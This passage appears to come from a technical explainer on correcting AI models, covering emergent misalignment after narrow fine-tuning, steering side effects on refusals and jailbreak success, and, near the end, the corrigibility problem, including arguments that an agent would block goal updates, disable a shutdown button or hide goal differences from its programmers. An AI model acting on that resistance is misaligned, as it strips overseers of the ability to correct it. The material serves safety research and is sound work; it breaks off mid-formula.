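One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model already represents. Such a character makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the training loss, but it also makes other bad behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They compared how active the directions were before and after the bad training. One direction that became more active had responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers.

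The training also weakens directions linked to helpful answers. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that restoring the strongest of these brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with almost no incoherent answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar persona directions in four open-weight models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to those directions, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

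In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model simply turns evil. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training prompts in the original model's activations. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They found no such consistent pattern when they told the original models to act evil. The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the best layer in each model.

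The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues compared the same content written as advice and as code, the code version caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. The direction associated with misalignment differed between datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

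The two accounts are partly compatible. Wang and colleagues' steering experiments are good evidence that persona directions can cause the behaviour, while Li and colleagues' results suggest that the training data determines which directions change and where the effects appear. The second account is more useful for a correction because engineers can use it to decide where to check for side effects first. If they train the chatbot on disputes about delivery rules, side effects are most likely in similar conversations, such as disputes about refunds.

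### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without behaving badly in other ways. But according to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that a general tendency to behave badly takes a smaller change to the model's parameters and is more stable.

A simple model shows how training on bad advice about one topic can affect others. Suppose the tendency to give bad advice on a topic is *s* + *d*, where *s* is shared by all topics and each topic has its own *d*. All of them start at zero, and training on medical examples has to raise the medical total to 1. Raising only the medical *d* requires a change of size 1, while raising *s* and the medical *d* to 0.5 each requires a change of size √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. Ordinary gradient descent finds the second solution because *s* and the medical *d* affect the medical answers equally.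 Every other topic then moves halfway towards bad advice, although the training included no examples from those topics.

Ordinary data helps because the shared change must then be offset on each topic with good answers, which makes the total change larger. If the training also includes good answers on *n* other topics, the smallest change that fits everything has *s* = 1/(*n* + 2). A topic left out of the training moves by a third when there are good answers on one other topic, and by a tenth when there are good answers on eight. Variety matters as well as quantity, since more examples on the same topic wouldn't reduce *s*.

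Changing the pace of training doesn't seem to be enough. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which vary the size of the parameter updates over time. No schedule gave clearly better broad behaviour at the same or lower training loss. The runs may all have reached the same kind of solution, so the experiment doesn't rule out a narrow solution.

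### How much training reverses it

Training on correct examples can also improve behaviour outside the subject of those examples. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment on their main test to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Correct examples from another subject therefore seem to reduce the broader misalignment more effectively than they remove the specific error the model was trained on.

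In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

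The company could make the same mistake if its good replies were all long and its bad ones short. The chatbot might learn to write long replies instead of learning the intended correction, and a test that used similar replies could fail to reveal this. Engineers should match the good and bad examples for length, tone and format, except where the correction is meant to change these.

### Keeping the lesson narrow

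Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to keep narrow training from changing a model's behavior elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to give harmful answers in one field and measured how well it learned to do this and how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions. The harmful training stands in for a correction here, so the first measure corresponds to efficacy and the second to a failure of locality. These are their results for medical advice.

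| Training | Misaligned general answers | Incoherent general answers | Harmful medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.75% | 11.21% | 51.73% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.58% | 0.54% | 35.77% |
| With an "evil" vector added | 0.17% | 1.88% | 29.67% |
| With a prompt to be evil | 9.75% | 4.75% | 52.47% |
| With 5% random ordinary data | 4.42% | 13.33% | 52.00% |
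| With 5% selected ordinary data | 1.48% | 10.62% | 52.35% |

The selected data gave the best combination of efficacy and locality. To choose it, the researchers ran candidate answers through aligned and misaligned models and scored each one by

(misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε),

where the small number ε stops unusually easy answers from dominating. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to write that answer, so including it in the training discourages misalignment. They also left out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. Across the four fields they tested, this reduced misaligned general answers by 94.3% on average. With 5,400 examples of the lesson, 5% is only about 270 extra conversations.

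The KL penalty worked less well when the training examples called for behavior very different from what the model already did. In one test, the researchers changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Models fine-tuned without the penalty answered 30–38% of these problems correctly, while models fine-tuned with it answered 0–1% correctly. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer (44.55% with the penalty, 41.60% without). Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

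### Adding the trait during training

In preventative steering, engineers train the model while adding a vector to its activations that pushes it towards an unwanted trait, and remove the vector after training. If the vector already supplies the trait, the parameters don't have to change to produce it. Suppose the training examples have a flattery level of 1 and the vector supplies 0.8. Training then has to add only 0.2, which is all that remains when the engineers remove the vector.

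Preventative steering could help if a company's only examples of correct answers about delivery rules came from an employee who flattered every customer. The company's chatbot could learn the rules from those examples without learning as much of the flattery. Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but they did not test whether it affected refusals of harmful requests.

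Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this with vectors for hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned three models on data showing each trait, adding the vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then used the HarmBench benchmark to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model complies with under standard test attacks.

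| Vector | Model | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait remaining at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

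The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination trait was still above 96% in every model. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the large change in refusals.

This side effect was an improvement, but much of it may have come from the vector reversing a weakening of refusals caused by the fine-tuning. Before steering, models fine-tuned on the hallucination data had far higher attack success than those fine-tuned on the sycophancy data (72% against 20% for Qwen2.5-7B), apparently because the hallucination data had weakened refusals. Tang and colleagues did not measure attack success before any fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether the steered models ended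 up safer than the originals.

Results sometimes differed on other benchmarks. On XSTest, a different set of unsafe prompts, Qwen2.5-7B still complied with roughly 25–30% after strong hallucination steering. With the sycophancy vector, attacks on Llama succeeded more often on HarmBench, but its compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. For Qwen2.5-14B, results on HarmBench didn't change overall, the rate on a third benchmark fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement, and compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

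Each result comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals, on a model of at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers chose the layers for the largest model by scaling up from the smaller Qwen model, so other layers might work better. The small changes with sycophancy could be partly noise, but noise is a much less likely explanation for the falls of 39 to 85 points with hallucination.

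Preventative steering may also be unsuitable for reinforcement learning. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics by rewarding correct answers, its accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66%. When they added a strong "evil" vector during training, accuracy instead fell to 38.33%. Mixing in ordinary data did not have this problem.

### Why some training forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues studied a small image network to find out why supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. They trained it to recognise digits and clothing, fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and then measured how much it had forgotten about clothing.

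The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting, explaining 96% of the variation. The size of the parameter changes explained only 34–58%, depending on the measure. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. Engineers can therefore estimate the risk of forgetting from the new examples, without testing every old skill.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because the model trains on its own attempts. Suppose the chatbot corrects a customer in a formal style 30% of the time and a chatty style 10% of the time, and gives in the other 60%. Rewarding both styles equally and keeping only the good replies gives 75% formal and 25% chatty, a KL divergence from the original of log 2.5, or 0.92. Training it to match examples that are all chatty gives log 10, or 2.30. Both versions always correct the customer,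 but the second has also had to change its style. (This uses the divergence averaged over the new model's replies. Averaging over the original's replies predicted forgetting slightly better in the experiment.)

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves in a simple classification model that this kind of style change can cause forgetting even if every example is correct. Lambert describes a practical case from Chu and colleagues, who trained models to follow street directions given as compass points and then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%.

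Supervised training can match or beat reinforcement learning if the examples suit the model. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels that kept the digit network as close as possible to the original, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. The company can apply this by having the agent generate several replies to each difficult customer and training it on the good ones. The researchers say they have not tested the link between forgetting and distance from the original network on the largest models.

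### When brief training is the better choice

Brief training is the better choice when the agent lacks something that the correction requires. Steering is poor at supplying facts, and reweighting can only change the balance among existing policies. The model that learned to answer questions in Faroese started at 0%, so it had no good answers to select or reinforce. Engineers then need written examples and have to accept a greater risk of forgetting.

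Brief further training is also better when the correction has to hold however someone words the request. In Ripa and Davies's tests of moral edits, LoRA held up far better than ROME when they reworded the description of the action. A company can write examples in many wordings, and it doesn't need to know where the network stores the behaviour.

Brief further training may be the only practical option for a robot with a single trained policy, because it has no library to combine and often no single fact to edit. The engineers could reward careful deliveries in simulation, including books and empty boxes as well as glass, so that slowing down for everything would reduce the robot's reward. They should keep the old parameters, because further training on the opposite examples may hide the new behaviour without restoring the old policy.

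## Checking what else a steering correction changed

Suppose the courier company has steered its chatbot to stop giving in to customers who are wrong about the delivery rules, and tests on new complaints confirm that it now corrects them. The same steering vector may also have made the chatbot colder towards upset customers or more willing to help someone break into a parcel locker, and tests on complaints about the rules would not detect either change. Researchers have measured such side effects more fully for steering than for other corrections, but most of the procedure for checking them also applies to edited or fine-tuned models.

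### How to look for side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each behaviour affects many others in three open-weight models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fixed their initial list of 67 behaviours in advance, so they could not drop any that gave awkward results. The list included empathy, use of analogies, asking for clarification and strictness of refusals.

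Testing whether steering changed a behaviour requires prompts that could elicit it. A request to repair code, for example, gives a chatbot little reason to show empathy, however it has been steered. The researchers therefore wrote six sets of prompts that give each behaviour a chance to appear without naming it: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing, and requests that are or seem close to harmful. They used 16 prompts from each set, 96 in all.

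For each steering vector, the researchers found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed usable, with perplexity at most 20% higher than normal and little repetition. They generated four replies to every prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. A separate language model then scored each reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

The next step is to fit a straight line to the scores for each prompt and average the slopes over all the prompts. If *wᵢ* is the width of the range of strengths for behaviour *i*, the effect of steering *i* on behaviour *j* is

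Δ*ᵢⱼ* = *wᵢ* × average slope.

Suppose the average empathy scores are 2.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 at steering strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The slope is −10 and the range is 0.04 wide, so raising the strength from −0.02 to 0.02 lowers empathy by 0.4 points. The cross-effect matrix lists all these effects, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

Some apparent effects will be due to chance. In Gemma-3-4B, 52 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and each was tested on 66 other behaviours, making 3,432 tests. Even if steering had no side effects, about 172 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and accepts the first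 *k* results. This aims to keep false results to 5% of those accepted, or about 56 of the 1,124 effects that passed in this model.

Engineers also need to rule out that any disturbance of the activations would have had the same effect. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength, although this control covered just a few conditions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a control closer to the real procedure. They shuffle the examples with and without the behaviour, then build a vector from them in the usual way. If this vector has the same side effects, the behaviour is not their cause.

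### What the cross-effect matrix shows

Ong and colleagues found significant effects in 33–50% of the pairs they tested, or about 22–33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points, about twice the smallest effect the tests could reliably detect. These are some of the largest effects in Gemma-3-4B.

| Steered towards | Behaviour that changed | Change in score |
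|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchiness | −0.89 |

If the company steered this model to explain its delivery policy more clearly, the model would probably also give unrequested advice. Some behaviours are much safer to steer than others. Steering this model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected only 9.

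A single pattern, ranging from terse replies to elaborate ones with more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Many vectors make the model more elaborate or more terse, whatever their names. Length explains at most 19% of the variation in the effects, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect a judge that prefers long replies. It also doesn't come from overlap between the 67 definitions, because the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered replies explains only about 10% of their variance.

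Engineers should therefore check early whether a correction has made the model wordier or terser, but this check isn't enough. About half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged when the researchers remove this pattern from the matrix, and in the two Gemma models, most of the effects on safety lie outside it. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) also finds significant changes in how steered text is organised, across three models and 15 dimensions of discourse. Its repair reversed about 78% of the unintended changes it targeted and kept the intended behaviour in roughly 93% of replies.

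The matrix is fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt it from each half of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73–0.86. It is less certain that people would notice the same changes. A second language model's scores closely matched the first's, but when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 important behaviours without seeing the model's scores, only four behaviours reached the agreement threshold set in advance.

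### Why similar vectors are a poor warning

Measuring all this takes about 128,000 replies per model, so engineers may want to compare the vectors instead. If the vector for correcting customers points in nearly the opposite direction to the one for empathy, they might expect the correction to reduce empathy. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is negative when two vectors point in opposing directions. It is the same calculation as the overlap that predicts ripple effects between facts.

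However, side effects are often asymmetric, unlike similarity. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps thorough answers include caveats, but concentrating on caveats makes the model cover less of the subject. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs. Each such pair has only one similarity value, so predicting the signs from it must get one of the two effects wrong.

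Cosine similarity is also a poor predictor of the size of the effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in behaviours held out of the fit, and the best of several refinements reached 23%. Different refinements worked best in different models, so an engineer would need to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method avoids the symmetry by representing the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour *i* has its vector *vᵢ*, which the engineers add at one layer. The other behaviour *j* has a probe *rⱼ*, a list of numbers trained to estimate the behaviour's score from activations a few layers later. A matrix *W*, also fitted to ordinary replies, estimates how a change at the first layer will look by the time it reaches the second. The forecast is

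predicted effect of *i* on *j* = (*Wvᵢ*) · *rⱼ*.

Suppose the vector for frankness is (1, 0) and the vector for brevity is (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.6. Suppose also that the probe for frankness is (1, −1), the probe for brevity is (1, 0), and *W* leaves vectors unchanged. Steering towards frankness then changes brevity by 1, but steering towards brevity changes frankness by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the layers in between instead double the second number, the brevity vector becomes (0.6, 1.6) and lowers frankness by 1.

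The method needs only 1,288–2,039 unsteered replies per model. The researchers flagged the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, and the forecast got the direction right in 68–78% of them, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. But plain cosine similarity got 66–75% of its own flagged pairs right, a difference that could be due to chance. The forecast was better at ranking the side effects of a new vector, with a rank correlation with the measured effects of 0.35–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast also covers behaviours for which nobody has found a working vector.

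The forecast flagged a tenth of the behaviours, and these included only 18–23% of the largest effects, although it predicted the direction correctly for at least 90% of those. Listing the behaviours that usually change most under steering works better, but that requires earlier measurements on the same model. Engineers can use the forecast to decide what to test first, but they still need to test the behaviours it doesn't flag.

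### What steering does to refusals

A change in a chatbot's empathy might annoy customers, but it is more serious if the chatbot becomes easier to talk into harmful answers. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models towards corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness (confidence in their own abilities as language models). They then measured the attack success rate on harmful requests in seven tests, one with the plain requests and six with standard attacks. The table averages the results over the three behaviours and seven tests.

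| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Testing only with plain harmful requests can miss this damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the success rate of plain requests by an average of only 0.6 points, but by 24.1 points under one of the attacks. Vectors unrelated to safety can also cause this damage. In the same model, a vector for shorter answers raised the average attack success rate by 8.0 points, and one for sycophancy raised it by 10.6.

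The company's correction subtracts a vector. Subtraction mostly lowered attack success in the two Qwen models, but raised it in Llama under some of the attacks. So even if steering towards a fault is dangerous, the company can't assume that steering against it is safe.

The *SteeringSafety* benchmark (2025) measures how steering one safety behaviour affects others, across nine areas that include refusal, bias and hallucination. A company could add it to its tests.

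### Does similarity to refusal predict the harm?

Researchers disagree about whether engineers can spot a dangerous steering vector without testing it on the model. The usual check compares the vector with the refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. A vector that points away from this direction should make the model refuse less.

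Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found strong support for the check. In five of their six models, the vectors' similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much they changed attack success. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained only 2%, but the reported statistics imply that this figure is based on only about nine vectors. All these figures come from the attack that showed the clearest effect.

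Ong and colleagues found no such relationship with 46–51 vectors per model. If there were one, the vectors most similar to the refusal direction would have made refusals stricter, but the correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. Given the uncertainty in these figures, the true correlation could be as high as 0.19, which is still too weak to serve as a safety check.

The two groups may disagree because they measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, including under attack, while Ong and colleagues measured how strict replies seemed on ordinary and borderline prompts, without attacks. A vector could weaken a model's resistance to attacks but barely change its everyday refusals. This explanation may be incomplete, because Li and colleagues also found that two vectors at opposite ends of the similarity scale changed false refusals of harmless requests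 in the direction the check predicts. The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement either, since both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B.

Overlap with the refusal direction seems to be only part of the reason steering vectors change attack success. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along that direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15–25% in the five larger models. In Li and Kasneci's later tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the same method lowered attack success only from 35.0% to 33.6%. Vectors with low similarity to the refusal direction therefore still need testing, though high similarity is a good reason to test carefully.

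### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and Kasneci's own method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering, learns which direction to remove. If *r* is a direction of length 1, the repaired vector is

*v*\* = *v* − (*r* · *v*)*r*, rescaled to the length of *v*.

If *v* is (2, 1) and *r* is (0, 1), for example, the subtraction gives (2, 0) and the rescaling gives about (2.24, 0).

To find *r*, the method compares the steered model with the original on harmful requests. It looks at the first few tokens of the reply and at words typical of refusals, such as "cannot". If the original model gives such a word probability *p* and the steered model gives it *q*, the safety loss is

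*L*_safety = average of Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

If *p* is 0.8 and steering lowers *q* to 0.4, the word adds 0.55 to the loss. If steering raises *q* to 0.9, the word subtracts 0.09. The method can therefore make the model refuse more often than it did originally, which is how attack success in Qwen2.5-7B could fall to 15.7%, below the 24.5% without steering.

A model that refused everything would minimise this loss, so the method adds two limits. *L*_effect, the KL divergence between the model with the repaired vector and the model with the original one, must stay below a small number ε on prompts about the intended behaviour. *L*_false, which measures any increase in refusals of harmless requests, must not exceed zero. The method enforces both by minimising

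*L*_safety + λ₁(*L*_effect − ε) + λ₂*L*_false

and adjusting the two multipliers as it goes. Each λ rises while its limit is broken and falls, though never below zero, while the limit holds.

An experiment on steering Llama 3.1 8B towards corrigibility shows why both limits matter. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the behaviour score runs from 0 to 10.

| | Attack success (points) | Corrigibility score | False refusals (points) |
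|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.35 | +1.68 | −1.80 |
| Repaired with both limits | +1.57 | +1.75 | −1.80 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.21 | +1.50 | +13.20 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.80 |
| Neither limit | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.43 |

Judged by attack success alone, the last version is the best of the five, although it refuses many harmless requests.

Across all behaviours, the repaired vectors kept an average of 105% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama. The effect may have grown in two of the models because, as Li and Kasneci suggest, the harmful part of a vector sometimes works against the useful part. The rescaling may also contribute, because it lengthens whatever remains after the subtraction. Removing two directions instead of one made Qwen2.5-7B slightly safer when steered towards power-seeking, but cut the intended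 effect by more than half.

Each vector needs its own repair, which takes about 90 minutes on one graphics processor for the two smaller models. When the researchers removed the average of the three learned directions from a sycophancy vector, attack success was 4.7 points above the unsteered rate. It was 5.5 points below the unsteered rate when they instead removed a direction learned for that vector.

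The repair is also incomplete. Averaged over the three behaviours, the repaired vectors raised attack success by at most 4.6 points in any test, but for corrigibility alone, at the highest strength in Llama, the success of one attack still rose by 12.5 points. The method also isn't designed to restore lost skills. Steering Llama towards corrigibility lowered its score on school mathematics by 6.8 points before the repair and 6.7 after it.

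### Repairing the layer instead

Engineers can also change the part of the network that receives the vector. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the feed-forward module at the steering layer with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few activations matter at a time. The transcoder is trained so that steering strengthens the intended behaviour without changing how the model answers harmful requests, and so that the model's output stays the same without steering. Engineers then freeze the transcoder and build a steering vector inside it by their usual method.

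The researchers tested this by steering a model towards corrigibility with an ordinary difference-of-averages vector. They measured the probability that the model chose the more corrigible of two answers, and how often attacks succeeded with three sets of harmful requests that they had not used in training.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible answers, no steering | 77.11% | 76.71% | 73.15% |
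| Corrigible answers, steered | 80.31% | 83.15% | 81.46% |
| Corrigible answers, steered with transcoder | 79.53% | 82.23% | 84.13% |
| Attack success, no steering | 11.44% | 17.16% | 10.92% |
| Attack success, steered | 45.85% | 25.82% | 32.77% |
| Attack success, steered with transcoder | 14.49% | 14.41% | 12.29% |

In Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering raised corrigibility by about 3 points but also raised attack success by 34 points. The transcoder removed most of the increase in attack success. It did better than OPIUM, an earlier repair that adjusts the steering vector using examples of behaviour to protect. With OPIUM alone, attack success was still 38.85%.

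However, the transcoder removes one of steering's main advantages, because setting the strength to zero no longer restores the original model unless engineers also put the old module back. Even without steering, Gemma-3-12B chose the corrigible answer 5 points more often with the transcoder than with its original module, so nearly half of its total gain came from the replacement itself.

### A test battery and what counts as passing

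The company can check one correction without a full cross-effect matrix. A test with 96 prompts, five strengths and four replies per prompt at each strength requires 1,920 replies. Before generating them, the company should list the behaviours it wants to protect, decide how much change it can accept in each, and choose the strength it plans to use.

The limits in this table are starting points, and a company whose chatbot gives medical advice would need stricter ones.

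| Check | What to run | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | New complaints about the rules, with random and shuffled vectors as controls | The chatbot corrects customers as often as required, and the controls don't produce the same change |
| Usable text | All replies | Perplexity rises by at most 20%, with no increase in unusable replies |
| Other behaviours | At least 96 prompts that give each behaviour a chance to appear | Each protected behaviour changes by less than 0.25 points |
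| Harmful requests | Plain requests and several standard attacks | Attack success rises by less than 2 points in every test |
| Harmless requests that look risky | Borderline requests that deserve an answer | False refusals rise by less than 2 points |
| Skills | Mathematics, general knowledge and the company's own tasks | Losses stay within the limit on every test |
| Unfamiliar use | The same checks in other languages and on new subjects | The same limits hold |
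| Simpler alternative | A prompt instruction that produces the same intended change | Steering has fewer side effects |

The whole confidence interval for the change should lie within the limit. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small test can miss a large change. Suppose attack success is 10% both before and after steering. With 100 separate requests in each test, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −8 to +8 points, so the company can't rule out a serious loss of safety. With 2,000 requests in each, it runs from about −2 to +2. Using the same requests before and after usually narrows the interval further.

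Significance tests are still useful for finding unexpected changes. If the company tests 66 other behaviours at the 5% level, it should expect about three false alarms even if nothing has changed, so it needs the Benjamini–Hochberg correction here too. It can then use new prompts to retest the behaviours that are still significant after the correction.

Each check needs its own pass mark, because an average can hide a failure. Yang and colleagues combine 11 measures of side effects into a single score, which makes methods easier to compare, but a gain in fluency could offset a loss in safety. They also plot side effects against the intended change at many steering strengths, which makes comparisons fairer because a method can appear to have few side effects only because it has little effect at all.

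The last check in the table comes from the same comparison, which covered 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. No form of activation steering produced a larger intended change than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. These tests involved adding a concept to replies, so they don't show that a prompt can suppress a fault learned in training, and sometimes it can't. But if an instruction works for the courier chatbot, the company has little reason to steer it.

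Testing in other languages matters because a correction can have its intended effect there but reduce the quality of replies more than it does in English. In the smaller Gemma model, a difference-of-averages vector worked about equally well in English and in four other languages, raising the target score by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2. But it lowered the relevance of replies by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages. Relevance fell further outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared, including prompting.

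If the vector fails only on harmful requests, removing a learned direction may be enough. If it fails on many behaviours, the engineers should first try a lower strength, or build the vector from examples that differ less in length and style. Each of these changes produces a different correction, so they need to rerun the whole battery of tests with prompts they haven't used to choose it.

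## Whether the agent will accept being corrected

An engineer may know how to change an agent's objective and still fail if the agent acts to prevent the change. The courier robot doesn't resist when the company stops it and enters a higher penalty for breakages. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) write that people could likewise simply stop and modify the AI systems of their time, but warn that this may no longer hold once a system can plan around the people who want to correct it.

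Resistance to correction would also make faults harder to find. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the usual plan for aligning a model as a long search for situations where it behaves badly, with more training to fix each one. The plan fails if the model hides its faults or behaves as though the training had worked when it hadn't.

### Why most goals favour staying the same

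Soares and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to keep that goal, because the agent judges a proposed change by the goal it has now. Suppose the robot expects to score 10 points by its present goal if it keeps that goal, and 0 if the company gives it a new one. If it would lose 1 point by blocking the update, it would still have 9, so it blocks. It would do the same if the update were uncertain, as long as the probability was above 10%.

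Telling the agent that its programmers meant to give it a different goal doesn't help, because the agent still chooses its actions by the goal it has. It may even give the agent a reason to hide the difference between the two goals.

An agent penalized for blocking updates would still gain by staying as it is, so it would have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare using such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

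Another idea is to leave the agent unsure of its goal. If it is trying to do what a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is, it can treat the person's request to stop as evidence that it should shut down. However, Hudson points out that this works only if the agent already aims at what the person wants. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure how to do it. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

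Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the argument considers one goal at a time. An agent may have several, and some, such as respect for people's preferences, may count against resisting. If the robot also lost 10 points for overriding its operators, blocking the update would leave it with −1, so it would accept the update. The argument therefore shows that many goals give an agent a reason to resist, but whether it acts on that reason depends on its other goals and their weights. The objection is fair, but it offers developers limited reassurance, because they could also get the goal of respecting people wrong.

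### Making the agent indifferent

Soares and colleagues study a simple correction, a button that shuts the agent down. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps working and *c* points if it shuts down, and there is an even chance that someone presses the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 5 + *c*/2 points. It can give up 1 point to disable the button, which leaves it with 9, or to press the button itself, which leaves it with *c* − 1. It does better to disable the button if *c* is below 8, and to press it if *c* is above 12.

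The robot leaves the button alone when the shutdown payoff is between 8 and 12, but this range shrinks as interference gets easier. The right payoff also changes while the robot works. If it finds a job worth 100 points, a shutdown payoff of 10 becomes far too low.

Utility indifference keeps adjusting the payoff so that the agent never has a stake in the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, motivates it with a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that defects. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or of the person. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is

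*U*_N if nobody presses the button, and *U*_S + *f*(*a*) if someone does,

where *U*_N scores its normal work, *U*_S scores shutting down properly, and *a* is its action before the button is or isn't pressed. The adjustment is

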